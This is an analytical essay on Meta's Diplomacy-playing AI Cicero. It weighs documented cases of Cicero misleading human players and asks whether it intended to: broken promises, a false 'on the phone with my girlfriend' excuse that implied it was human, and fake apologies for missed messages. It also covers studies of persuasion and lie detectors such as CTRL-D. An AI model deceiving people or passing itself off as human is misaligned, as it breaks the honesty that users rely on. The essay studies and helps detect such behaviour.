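Both terms assume that the deceiver plays the move it has kept hidden. In an invented example, Germany plans to attack Norway and has an expected score of 0.230 if England believes its promise about Sweden, but only 0.180 if England guards Norway. The lie's edge is the difference, 0.050, or five percentage points of the game's total score. The real values are predictions by Cicero's software about a single turn, not observed gains. The researchers use the edge to help recognise lies, but they do not report whether Cicero's lies had a larger or smaller edge than people's.

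## Which of Cicero's deceptions are documented, and did it intend them?

The public argument about Cicero's honesty has mostly concerned a few particular messages rather than how often it misled players. Park and colleagues describe four occasions on which Cicero misled a human player, and call one of them premeditated. The messages gave players false information, but whether Cicero intended to mislead anyone depends on how its software produced each message.

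### The four cases, and a fifth

The best-known case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against human opponents. *We need to talk about Cicero* follows the exchange message by message. Cicero first asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea. It then agreed to support England there and, according to Park and colleagues, promised to defend England if anyone invaded. Finally, it told Germany to go ahead and added, "England thinks I'm supporting him."

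Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep. They argue that because Cicero discussed the attack with Germany before it offered England protection, it can't have made the offer sincerely and changed its mind afterwards. They present selected messages to each side but no orders, so the case doesn't show what Cicero's units did when the turn ended.

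In the second case, from the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards it proposed to Germany that they attack England. This time the promise came before the hostile plan, and Park and colleagues call it a betrayal.

In the third case, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, but attacked Russia anyway. Russia asked why, and said Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Park and colleagues credit this case to Belfield, who wrote about it in 2022.

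The last documented deception was about Cicero's absence from a game, not its moves. Its servers went down for ten minutes, and when it came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, posted the exchange on Twitter with a "lol".

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay written a month after Cicero's launch, adds a stranger example. Cicero, playing Turkey, told a human ally that it would move a fleet into the Black Sea to support the ally's move into Romania. But Cicero was already supporting that move from Bulgaria and had confirmed this to the ally, so the reason made no sense. The essay suggests that Cicero may have wanted the fleet there to threaten the ally, although the game ended soon after without an attack. If so, Cicero told the truth about the move but gave a false reason for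 it.

### What a handful of cases can show

Park and colleagues report "numerous examples of deception" in the transcripts Meta had published, but they don't say how many, and they didn't search the human players' messages in the same games for comparison. Two of their four cases come from one game, which Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The other two were already public.

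A search like this would find broken promises even from a fairly honest player. In the 2024 games, Cicero broke an estimated 38 promises in 6,960 messages to people, about half the human rate per message. At Cicero's rate, the 5,277 messages it sent in the league would contain about 29 broken promises. This figure is rough because the two sets of games differed in several ways, but that many would easily be enough examples for a paper.

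So the cases can't establish whether "largely honest" was a fair description. They also can't support Park and colleagues' statement that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies", which is about a pattern, or their description of it as an "expert liar", which is about skill. But a single case can refute a claim that something never happens, so the North Sea exchange matters more than the others. If Cicero planned that deception in advance, the developers were wrong about what their design prevented.

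### Did Cicero plan to deceive England?

A human player who arranges an attack and then promises the victim protection a minute later is almost certainly lying. People keep their plans from one message to the next, so the timing would be very strong evidence of intent.

Cicero's software recalculates its plan after every message, so discussing an attack with Germany does not prove that it still planned one when it wrote to England. It could have come to send the promise in at least three ways.

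Cicero's plan may have changed twice. England's message could have briefly made supporting England look best, and a later exchange with Germany could have changed the plan back. *We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. Two reversals at convenient moments would be a remarkable coincidence in a randomly chosen conversation, but Park and colleagues were searching thousands of messages for the most suspicious ones.

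Or Cicero may have sent a promise that already contradicted its plan. If roughly one such message per game got past the filter meant to catch them, the league contained about 40, and anyone searching for apparent lies would probably find some of them.

The third possibility is that there was no specific plan behind the promise. Diplomacy has no conditional orders, so a player can order a unit to support England this turn but can't order it to defend England "if anyone invades". The dialogue model was trained on millions of human messages, many of which must have contained reassurances of this kind, and a loosely worded one might barely affect the filter's estimate of what Cicero would do.

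All of these explanations are compatible with the design, and the evidence doesn't let us choose between them. The intents Cicero computed while writing to England would help a great deal, but Park and colleagues base their argument only on the messages.

Their summary also makes the stronger claim that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance to trick England into leaving itself undefended. This doesn't fit what is known about the software. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the players' actions for the current turn. Its plans were lists of moves, with no place for a step such as "reassure England first", so the planning module could not have prepared the alliance as a trick.

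Cicero's message to Germany, "England thinks I'm supporting him", reads like a confession, but Cicero could have written it without a separate record of a scheme. The dialogue model's input includes its conversations with all six opponents, so it could have picked up the earlier promise from the transcript and described its effect to Germany. The message is still damaging because it shows that the software had the information it needed to recognise that England was mistaken, and Cicero did not correct England.

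### Applying the two definitions

Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a pattern of false beliefs that serves some aim other than the truth, but it doesn't require an intention to mislead. In an appendix, they also discuss the traditional definition of lying, which is saying something you believe is false with the intention that the listener believe it. The table applies both definitions to the five cases.

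| Case | Relation to Cicero's plan | Deception by Park and colleagues' definition | Intention to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea promise | Changed twice, contradicted, or too vague to match | Yes, if part of a pattern | Not established |
| Demilitarised zone | Probably matched at first, then the plan changed | Yes, if part of a pattern | Probably not when promised |
| Agreement with Russia | Probably matched at first, then the plan changed | Yes, if part of a pattern | Probably not when promised |
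| Girlfriend excuse | No plan behind it | Yes, but as imitation | No evidence |
| Reason for the Black Sea move | Move matched, reason had no plan behind it | Doubtful, may be confusion | No evidence |

Cicero makes each plan as if no more messages will follow, so its promises tend not to account for a better offer that may arrive a minute later. This is a regular feature of the design, and it produces false beliefs that can help Cicero win. Park and colleagues can reasonably call that systematic even if no single promise was a lie.

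Their treatment of the girlfriend excuse is less convincing. In the appendix, they attribute it to Cicero's goal of building trust to win the game. But the plan that guides a message contains only moves, so the excuse did not come from the planning module. The dialogue model was prone to inventing personal details, and a person might well write an excuse about a phone call after being away for ten minutes.

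The definition covers the excuse anyway, because Park and colleagues list imitating text among the outcomes that a system may pursue instead of truth. The drawback is that almost any falsehood a language model regularly picks up from its training data would count as deception, including ones that benefit nobody. They also mention the philosopher Roy Sorensen's broader definition of lying, "asserting what one does not believe", which has a similar problem because, if Cicero has no beliefs, everything it asserts is a lie.

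Cicero's explanation to Russia deserves the same caution. The planning module predicts what other players will do, so fear of a Russian attack may have contributed to the decision. But the dialogue model that wrote the reply did not receive the calculations behind the attack. It generated a reason that a player in Austria's position might give, based on the conversations, the board, past orders and the current plan. That reason may have been accurate by luck, but it wasn't a report of Cicero's reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their models have little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions.

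### Can software intend to mislead?

Park and colleagues argue that the answer to this question may well be yes, though they do not think their case depends on it. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system and not by what the system is made of. Some functionalists hold that wanting something is just being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On such a view, a program can have beliefs and goals if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

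Park and colleagues also answer two common objections. Some researchers say that language models only play roles, but Park and colleagues reply that a model can adopt a deceptive role, which can also do harm. Others say that such models merely predict the next word. Park and colleagues reply that we still need to know whether the predictions tend to leave people with true or false beliefs.

Cicero's developers published how its parts fit together, so we can look for intent in its design. The closest thing Cicero has to an intention to influence beliefs is its value filter, which discards draft messages based on their predicted effect on the recipient's play. The developers wrote that in this calculation "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs".

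The value filter favours drafts that leave England unprepared for an attack, while the filter that checks messages against the plan is designed to stop Cicero from denying that one is coming. A functionalist therefore has a reasonable case that Cicero meant to keep England unaware of the attack, but a weaker case that it meant to tell England something false.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the blogger Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, and that a combination of honest parts can deceive. If certain truthful statements tend to lead to positions where betrayal is advantageous, training could come to favour those statements even if no component represents a lie.

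The essay correctly objects that the dialogue model took no part in the training that taught Cicero to win. This weakens the argument, but part of it still holds. Cicero suggests the moves that suit it best, so it could honestly suggest a move that takes England's fleet out of Norway this turn, then recalculate next turn and send its own army in. England would have good reason to feel deceived, even though every message was true when Cicero sent it.

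### What the developers and Meta replied

Park and colleagues say that Cicero's developers claimed it would "never intentionally backstab", and set out to show that this is false. The phrase comes from a tweet by Mike Lewis, one of the developers. He wrote that Cicero was designed never to intentionally backstab and that its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take. He then added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind ...", a sentence that Park and colleagues leave out. Only the North Sea case might contradict the full statement, since the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia both look like changes of mind.

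Lewis's colleagues were not always so careful. Meta's promotional video implied that Cicero was "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative", and gave no indication of how quickly it could drop a promise. *We need to talk about Cicero* reads the ellipsis in Lewis's tweet as a knowing hint and suspects that the developers were wilfully naive, but an ellipsis is weak evidence. The essay also notes that Meta released the transcripts in which its critics found their evidence, and doubts that the team had seen the incidents and hidden them.

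Other developers described honesty as good strategy. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, wrote that backstabbing "tends to get devalued by CICERO", and that it got clearly better results by being honest and working with allies over the long term. Adam Lerer, another team member, wrote that Cicero did not use deception effectively, partly because it was bad at judging how much a particular lie would hurt its later cooperation with the other player, and that this was also why the team "abandoned" deception.

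*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* raises the possibility that Lerer meant the team first tried to build a deceptive Cicero. That would fit Screenshot's report that early versions were outright deceptive. Either way, his remark suggests that Cicero's honesty was at least partly a response to a technical weakness. That reason for honesty would not apply to a successor that could estimate the downside of each lie.

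Goff's remark is also hard to reconcile with how the planning module works, since the module doesn't account for what a lie does to a relationship. It could have learned from simulated games that attacking a neighbour often leaves it worse off, but that is a reason to attack less, not a reason to keep promises. It certainly had the ability to betray. Some of the same researchers had built an earlier AI, Diplodocus, for Diplomacy without messages, and *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a strong human player who said "Oh boy could it stab!" after watching it ruin one opponent after another who had sided with it.

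Meta was asked about deception again in May 2024, when the journal *Patterns* published Park and colleagues' paper. In a statement carried by FinTech Weekly, a spokesperson said the Cicero work was "purely a research project" and that the models were trained solely to play Diplomacy. The statement addressed concerns about where the software might be used, but not whether it had misled people in its games. It also contrasts with the launch announcement, in which Meta AI called Cicero's technology "relevant to many other applications" and imagined assistants that could teach someone a new skill over a long conversation.

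The critics held to their position, calling Meta's assurances "rosy claims" and Cicero "a master of deception" in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. Park told Courthouse News that the team had found many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving human players. The reporter added that it was unclear whether Meta had lied or Cicero had started acting dishonestly on its own. A third explanation fits the evidence better than either. The developers' claim was about whether each message matched Cicero's plan at the time, but many people thought it was about whether Cicero kept its word.

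Critics argue that, even if software can't intend anything, for managing risks we should ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. That test is sensible for deciding whether to worry, but less helpful for deciding what to fix. If Cicero had been planning its lies, the developers would have had to change its objective. If it was dropping its plans without telling anyone, they could have had it send England a short message whenever the plan changed, although it would have lost the chance to make some surprise attacks.

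### Is it wrong to lie in a game that allows lying?

Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, thinks words like "betrayal" are misleading here. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), he points out that backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and that the rules permit both. He cares more that human players know their opponents can bluff them, including AI opponents. He also says people should always know when they are interacting with an AI.

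This is a good defence of the broken promises. England and Russia were playing a game in which everyone expects to be betrayed eventually, and they could have betrayed Cicero too. *We need to talk about Cicero* likewise considers lying in such a game banal at worst and rational at best. Its author objects to calling the lies something else, a habit that would be disastrous in systems with more at stake.

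Park and colleagues could accept most of this, because England's treatment isn't their main concern. They argue that Meta tried hard to build an honest system and failed, and that others may fail in the same way where the people deceived haven't agreed to play. The first claim holds if honesty means keeping promises. But there is little evidence for their view that Cicero learned to deceive, since its dialogue model learned by imitation and nobody rewarded it for misleading messages that worked.

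Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, commented on Cicero for the UK's Science Media Centre, and Science Media Centre Spain republished his remarks. He argued that a system built to win at Diplomacy will naturally use deceit, and that the people who set its goals share the responsibility. He also asked whether the greater deceiver was the system or the company that had assured the public the system could win without lying.

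The girlfriend excuse is the hardest of the cases to defend as part of the game because it encouraged a player to believe that a program was a person. Diplomacy players accept that others may lie about Norway or the North Sea, and some no doubt invent excuses for being away from the keyboard. But the rules don't cover misleading players about whether they are facing a program, and the developers had decided not to tell them.

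## Did Cicero win by persuading people or by playing the board better?

Cicero won mostly by playing the board better, judging by the published games. In the 2024 study, people followed Cicero's suggestions about half as often as they followed each other's, and Cicero still finished well ahead of them. Its messages probably helped too, but we don't know how much, because there seem to be no published games in which Cicero played against people without sending messages.

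### How often Cicero won

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, or 83% (the paper prints 84%), which they take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games, or 59%, if every seat had the same chance of winning. With equal chances, it would win 20 or more games about one time in a hundred, so Cicero was stronger, but by less than the 83% win rate suggests.

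Counting by seat shows the gap better. Each Cicero had a 20% chance of winning its game and each person had 6%, while seven equal players would have 14% each. People had a slight advantage in the powers they were assigned, since one of them played France, usually considered the easiest power, in 14 of the 24 games. The paper doesn't define a win, but games usually stopped after 14 turns, so the winner was presumably whoever held the most supply centres.

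In the later study by Gu and colleagues, Cicero won eight of 12 games. People held 41 of the 84 seats and Cicero held the rest, so it would have won about six games by chance. Eight wins is weak evidence of an advantage, and the result is harder to interpret because Cicero was also advising the human players.

The average number of supply centres at the end of the 24 games shows where Cicero's advantage lay:

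| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when playing powers that need careful coordination, such as Italy with its mix of armies and fleets, and fall behind with simpler powers such as Austria. I'm cautious about this because the averages rest on about ten human seats per power (only five for England), and Turkey needs fleets too. Austria also starts between Italy, Russia and Turkey, and depends on at least one of them leaving it alone. People who ended up with one centre as Austria may have failed at diplomacy as much as at tactics.

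Each Cicero was both talking and moving in these games, so the results can't tell us which of the two won them.

### How often suggestions changed a player's moves

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the move that a sender suggested (a) with the recipient's initial intent (I), meaning the moves the recipient had planned before the turn's talk, and with the recipient's final orders (F):

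Per(a, I, F) = 1 if a ∈ F and a ∉ I, and 0 otherwise

In the paper's example, Germany plans to sail to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes there instead. This counts as one success for England. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, the score would be 0.

The researchers found the suggestions with the same program they used to find broken promises, and it worked better on suggestions. In a sample of around 4,800 messages, its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.72, for an F-score of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for broken promises.

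People and Cicero each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. The table uses that figure to estimate how many suggestions each success rate covers.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Estimated suggestions | Success rate | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 182 | 21.1% | 38 |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 557 | 10.9% | 61 |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 412 | 8.6% | 35 |
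| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 1,066 | 7.0% | 75 |

A person's suggestion to another person was about twice as likely to work as Cicero's. The gap is too big to be chance if the suggestions were independent, but they came from a few dozen people at most.

Cicero nearly made up for this by writing more. It sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while one person sent another about 16. That works out to a Cicero changing a given person's moves about 0.23 times per game, compared with about 0.27 times for a human player.

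The formula misses much of what players would call persuasion. Talking someone out of a move counts only if they then play the specific alternative the sender named, and calming a suspicious neighbour doesn't count if the neighbour keeps to the original plan. The formula can also give undeserved credit. If Russia talks Germany into moving to Sweden and England happens to have suggested the same move, England gets a success as well.

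**Cicero's choice of suggestions may also lower its score.** It only suggests moves that it predicts the recipient is fairly likely to play, so many of its suggestions will match what the recipient had already planned. Gu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. At the start of a turn, about 80% of the moves beginners had in mind matched the ones Cicero would have chosen for them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues don't specify whether suggesting a move that the recipient had already planned counts as a failed attempt. If it does, this could greatly affect the comparison between Cicero and people. If, hypothetically, 60% of Cicero's suggestions and 30% of people's matched the recipient's plan, Cicero's success rate on the remaining suggestions would be 27%, close to the human rate of 30%.

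### Did knowing about the AI make people harder to persuade?

The players in these games knew that an AI was taking part, and they suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other. A player who thinks Germany is played by an AI that is probably lying has a good reason to ignore its suggestions. Meta's league would be the natural comparison, because its players didn't know an AI was taking part, but Meta didn't collect players' plans before each turn's talk, so nobody can calculate the same success rates for it.

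The 2024 data allow a rough check, because Cicero's software does not judge whether a sender is human. People persuaded Cicero 8.6% of the time and other Ciceros did so 7.0% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. If people had only the same proportional edge with human recipients, Cicero would have persuaded people about 17% of the time. Its actual rate was 10.9%, which suggests that about six of the ten points between Cicero and people came from how human recipients reacted to Cicero.

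I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. A good argument or a friendly tone may sway a human recipient but have no effect on Cicero. In that case people really are more persuasive, and the check can't detect it. Human recipients were also reacting to more than the warning. Cicero's messages were sometimes confusing, and it was usually the stronger opponent, so people had reasons other than its being an AI to prefer working with each other.

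Researchers could test these explanations using the players' guesses about who was human. If players who mistook Cicero for a person followed its suggestions about as often as they followed real people's, the warning would explain most of the gap.

Cicero's resistance to persuasion is partly deliberate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes a test of a model that only imitates human players. In one position, the model gave England a 94% chance of convoying its army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this. After that message, the model gave the convoy to Belgium an 85% chance. People rarely write such messages in human games unless there is an agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one. Cicero's planning module also considers whether the move would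 be good for England, and the developers report that this removes the weakness.

### Removing the language in games among copies

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with no people at all. Seven copies of Cicero played each game. Three of them, chosen at random, could send messages, and the other four played in silence. The three talkers in a game all had the same kind of language, with 60 games for each kind:

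- **Full language:** Cicero's ordinary messages.
- **Moves only:** only messages about actions in the game got through.
- **Random messages:** the software sent a message from an old human game, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year but not to what was happening on the board.

A regression then estimated how much each factor added to the number of supply centres a player finished with. Compared with random messages, the best kind of language, the moves-only version, added 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so full language did no better. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

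Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the choice of language. That ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the estimated effect of language, can't be told apart from zero. The interval around that estimate is also fairly wide, and the data don't exclude a gain of 0.9 centres from language, which would be nearly a fifth of the average player's final count of about 4.9.

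A bigger problem is that the baseline was a Cicero sending random messages rather than one that couldn't talk. The result shows that sensible messages gained a Cicero little more than random ones did, but not how a Cicero that could talk did against one that couldn't. The same games contain that comparison, but the paper's text gives no estimate for it. It does print one game's result to illustrate the data, in which the three Ciceros that could talk finished with 23 of the 34 centres. One game is too little evidence, but the same count over all 180 would be useful.

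USC Viterbi reported in an article that Cicero kept its high score in these experiments even when it couldn't send messages, which suggested that negotiation played little part in its skill. The article's account of the experiments left out that the opponents were also copies of Cicero.

### Why copies can't stand in for people

Cicero's estimate of its prospects doesn't take the dialogue into account, so a copy of Cicero doesn't become a more loyal ally after friendly messages or retaliate after rude ones. Copies also predict each other's moves with much the same method they use to choose their own, so they rely less on messages to learn each other's plans.

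A person who kept getting messages about a war that wasn't happening would soon stop cooperating with the sender, but the copies of Cicero that sent such random messages did about as well as the others.

Meta's developers had already run simulations that show how much the choice of opponent matters. In each pairing, one version of Cicero played 280 games against six copies of either a program that imitated human players or the ordinary Cicero. An average score is 14.3%, and the margins of error are between one and two points.

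| The single player | Score against six imitators | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero writing without plans or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | Not reported |
| Cicero neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a weaker estimate of who is winning | 25.8% | 8.2% |

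Against the imitators, Cicero's messages added far more to its score than its strategy did. It lost 18 points when it sent no messages, but only six when the developers replaced its judgement of the board with a version that had learned only from human games. Cicero did slightly better without its plans and filters because it sent more messages, so the quality of the messages hardly mattered. The imitators responded to a talkative player as if it were friendly, and the developers warn against relying on such tests.

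Against six Ciceros, the order was reversed, with better judgement of the board adding about six points and sending more messages adding nothing measurable. But a Cicero that ignored language altogether scored 10.5% instead of 14.3%, a loss of about a quarter, which suggests that language is useful even among copies. Some or all of that loss may come from not listening, because a player that ignores the conversation is worse at predicting what its opponents will do.

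People are presumably harder to persuade than the imitators and easier to persuade than Cicero. But nobody knows where they fall in that range, so it is unclear how much of Cicero's success in the league was due to its messages.

### What talking gained in the league

The developers have some evidence from games with people. They compared Cicero's actual orders in the 40 league games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. In each set of orders, they counted the coordinated supports, meaning those that matched the move the supported player made.

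Cicero's actual orders supported other players 6.9 times per game, and 2.6 of those supports matched what the other players were doing. The orders it had before it talked with them included 2.1 matching supports per game. In the same positions, Diplodocus, the developers' AI for Diplomacy without messages, would have offered more supports, 7.4 per game, but 1.6 of them would have matched.

Cicero gained about half an extra coordinated support per game by talking, a 25% increase. Supports that changed the outcome of a turn rose by a third, from 1.1 to 1.5. These are modest gains over 16 turns, but one well-timed support can take a supply centre, and the developers don't estimate how the extra supports affected the score.

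The comparison may also understate the value of talk. The developers recalculated only Cicero's orders and left the other players' orders unchanged, though those players had written them after talking with Cicero. If Cicero had stayed silent, some of them would probably have helped somebody else.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, quotes Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert on Meta's team, on another way messages helped Cicero. He says that when Cicero planned to betray a player or do something they would dislike, it often just stopped writing to them. If the two were still working together, it would open the next turn by apologising that it hadn't seen their message in time and claiming it would otherwise have changed its orders.

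According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person. The player would often accept it as an honest mistake and keep cooperating, which left Cicero in a much better position than if it had asked first.

The 2024 formula would miss this persuasion completely, because the apology doesn't suggest a move. The apology is also usually false, since the software reads each message as it comes in. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked up the line from human players, who often write it after a silence.

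His account is one team member's recollection and includes no counts. He says the filter for strategic value would reject all of the honest drafts, leaving nothing to send, but in the published design that filter removes at most three drafts out of eight. A complete silence would have to involve the other filters or the part of the software that decides when to write. The behaviour itself is easier to believe, because the viewer on the Sufficient Velocity forum independently noticed one of the Ciceros making nearly the same excuse.

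### Has anyone limited Cicero's language in games with people?

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games with the same set-up as their first 24, except that Cicero could only send messages about moves, according to an appendix to their paper. If Cicero had kept winning at the same rate, that would have been much stronger evidence that it won through better play on the board than the games among copies of Cicero were.

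They don't seem to have published any results. Wongkamjan's list of publications for 2025 has two later papers on Diplomacy, one about detecting lies and one about Cicero as an adviser. The games may have taken place without leading to a paper.

The adviser study comes closest to testing this with people. Gu and colleagues randomly assigned each player on every turn to receive suggested messages, suggested moves, both or neither. They then used a regression over 1,070 player turns to estimate how each kind of help affected the number of centres a player gained or lost that turn.

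Players who got both suggested moves and suggested messages did best. Suggested moves alone helped slightly. Players with no help had a small disadvantage of about 0.05 centres per turn, or 0.7 centres over a 14-turn game, and players who got only suggested messages also did worse.

This fits the view that Cicero's strength is in its moves. It also suggests that Cicero's messages are useful mainly alongside the moves they were written for, since a request for support is of little use to a player planning something else. But the effects are small, and the study measured gains within a single turn, while a friendly message in spring may not help until the following year.

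Players seldom sent the suggested messages as written. In the survey afterwards, they said the messages were handy for quick, simple exchanges but inadequate for complicated ones, where the suggestions often didn't fit their alliances. Experienced players found the suggested moves interesting but sometimes short-sighted about how allies would react.

The beginners, who had never played Diplomacy before, gained the most when Cicero suggested both moves and messages. In the five games where they got both, only one beginner was eliminated, and in the other four the beginners finished with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues note that three or four players are typically eliminated in a game. The beginners did their own negotiating, with Cicero's help when they wanted it.

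## Can Cicero's lies be detected from its messages or its intents?

When Germany promises England that its fleet will go to Sweden, England can judge the promise only by its wording and the position on the board. If Cicero is playing Germany, a researcher running the software can also record the move it was planning when it wrote the promise. This would be the best evidence of the three, but researchers have hardly used it to detect lies. Most lie detectors use the wording or the board, and were trained on lies told by people.

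### Detecting lies from the words

Peskov and colleagues used their 12 labelled games to train a lie detector called Context LSTM + Power. An LSTM is a neural network that processes text word by word while keeping a running summary. The detector's inputs are a message, the messages before it, and the difference in strength between the two players.

In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this model on 1,000 messages from the same games, 80 of them lies. It had a precision of 0.263 and a recall of 0.171, so it flagged about 52 messages, of which about 14 were lies. (The paper's text gives the precision as 0.104, but only 0.263 fits the published F-score of 0.207.) Random flags would have been right 8% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but it still raised nearly three false alarms for every lie it caught.

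*PU-Lie* (2025) describes a later classifier for the same 12 games. Its developers treated messages without a lie label as a mixture of truths and lies, which is sensible because a careless sender can leave a lie unmarked. In one of their examples of a lie, Italy asks "We're friends, right?" and insists that every message it has sent that game was true. Comparing the message with Italy's orders would miss this lie, because it names no move, but a text classifier might catch it.

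Language models can also explain their suspicions, but not always well. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) includes a conversation from the first turn of a game, in which France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack England. The AI commentary labels this a lie on the grounds that France was the one who wanted the attack. France had not said that, and had just remarked that it struggles to attack England with only one fleet. England replied that Germany had been urging it to deal with France first, which fits France's story. France may still have been lying, but these messages don't support the reason given.

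Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report running Peskov's model on Cicero's messages, and the games used for *PU-Lie* had no AI players. A text classifier would probably do worse on Cicero than on people. Human liars know their messages are false, which can affect their wording, and Wongkamjan and colleagues cite research showing that players' language changes before a betrayal. But if Cicero promises Sweden in minute one and switches to Norway in minute three, it wrote that promise in the same way as the promises it keeps, so the wording can't contain any trace of the later decision.

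The classifier might do better at spotting a planned attack, because Cicero's filters tend to leave it with vague replies when its plan is hostile. But a vague reply isn't a lie, and people often send them for innocent reasons.

### Checking whether an offer is too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2025 detector, CTRL-D ("CounTerfactual RL against Deception", where RL stands for reinforcement learning), adds information about the board. It compares the scores players could expect under different combinations of moves. These estimates come from Cicero's value function, the part of the software that rates how well each player is doing, and CTRL-D uses them to assess whether a human player's offer is suspicious.

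The detector first translates a message into a proposal, using the same kind of parser that the 2024 study used to find broken promises. A proposal consists of the moves that the sender wants from the recipient and the moves that the sender promises in return. The detector then calculates three numbers, two of which concern the possible victim:

Bait = (victim's expected score if both players follow the proposal) − (victim's expected score if only the sender follows it)

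Switch = (victim's expected score if both players follow the proposal) − (victim's expected score if the victim follows it and the sender does something else)

Bait measures how attractive the offer is if it's honest, Switch measures how much the victim loses by trusting a dishonest offer, and Edge measures how much the sender gains if the victim believes the lie.

Suppose Germany asks England to support its fleet into Sweden, and England would otherwise guard Norway. If both follow the proposal, England's expected score is 0.160. If England guards Norway anyway, its score is 0.140. If England gives the support and Germany attacks Norway, England's score is 0.090. These invented figures give a Bait of 0.020 and a Switch of 0.070, so England would gain a little by trusting an honest Germany and lose much more by trusting a dishonest one. If the Edge is 0.050, as in the earlier example, Germany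 would profit from lying.

The detector has no access to either player's actual plans. It estimates the victim's plan by sampling a move from Cicero's policy, the part of the software that predicts what players will do, and it assumes some alternative move for the sender. The three numbers therefore describe how a lie could work in that position, whether or not the sender intends one.

A large Switch is also common in honest deals, since most offers of support leave somebody exposed. The detector therefore needs to learn which combinations of wording and Bait, Switch and Edge values go with lies. The language model BERT turns the message into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines these with the three values to classify the message.

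Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on a small set of messages, made up of 344 (59 of them lies) whose negotiated moves experts had written out and 1,500 more whose moves the parser had extracted.

### How well the detector worked

CTRL-D was compared with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose language model from Meta. Llama received the message, a description of the board, and the orders Cicero would predict for the sender if Cicero ignored all dialogue.

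The researchers used Llama to detect deception in two ways. For "direct judgement", Llama classified whether the sender was being deceptive. For "alignment judgement", it compared each predicted order with the conversation, and the researchers counted a message as deceptive if at least half of the orders didn't match.

| Method | Messages flagged out of 1,000 | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
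| Llama, direct judgement | 455 | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, alignment judgement | About 35 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Peskov's model | About 52 | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| CTRL-D | 20 | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with moves corrected by hand | 25 | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |

Llama's direct judgement had the highest recall, but only because it flagged 455 messages, nearly half of the total. It caught about 43 of the 80 lies, while flagging 455 messages at random would catch about 36. Llama relied too heavily on Cicero's predictions. In one case, France truthfully described a supporting move, but Llama called the message deceptive because Cicero had predicted that France's army in Munich would hold. A player usually has several reasonable sets of orders, so an unexpected move is weak evidence of a lie. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so its result is little evidence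 of what a large current model could do.

CTRL-D did much better, although its recall was low. Wongkamjan and colleagues had aimed for high recall because they wanted a tool that would flag *possible* deception and make players think twice.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal about moves, so there was nothing to calculate. Even if it had caught every other lie, its recall would have been only 39 out of 80, or 0.49. Correcting the parser's errors by hand in the remaining 20 messages helped CTRL-D catch five more.

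The detector's only false alarm was over a deal Germany offered Russia, promising not to interfere with a Russian attack if Russia kept its Baltic fleet occupied with England. The detector correctly identified that Germany could gain in the short term by breaking the deal, but Germany kept it.

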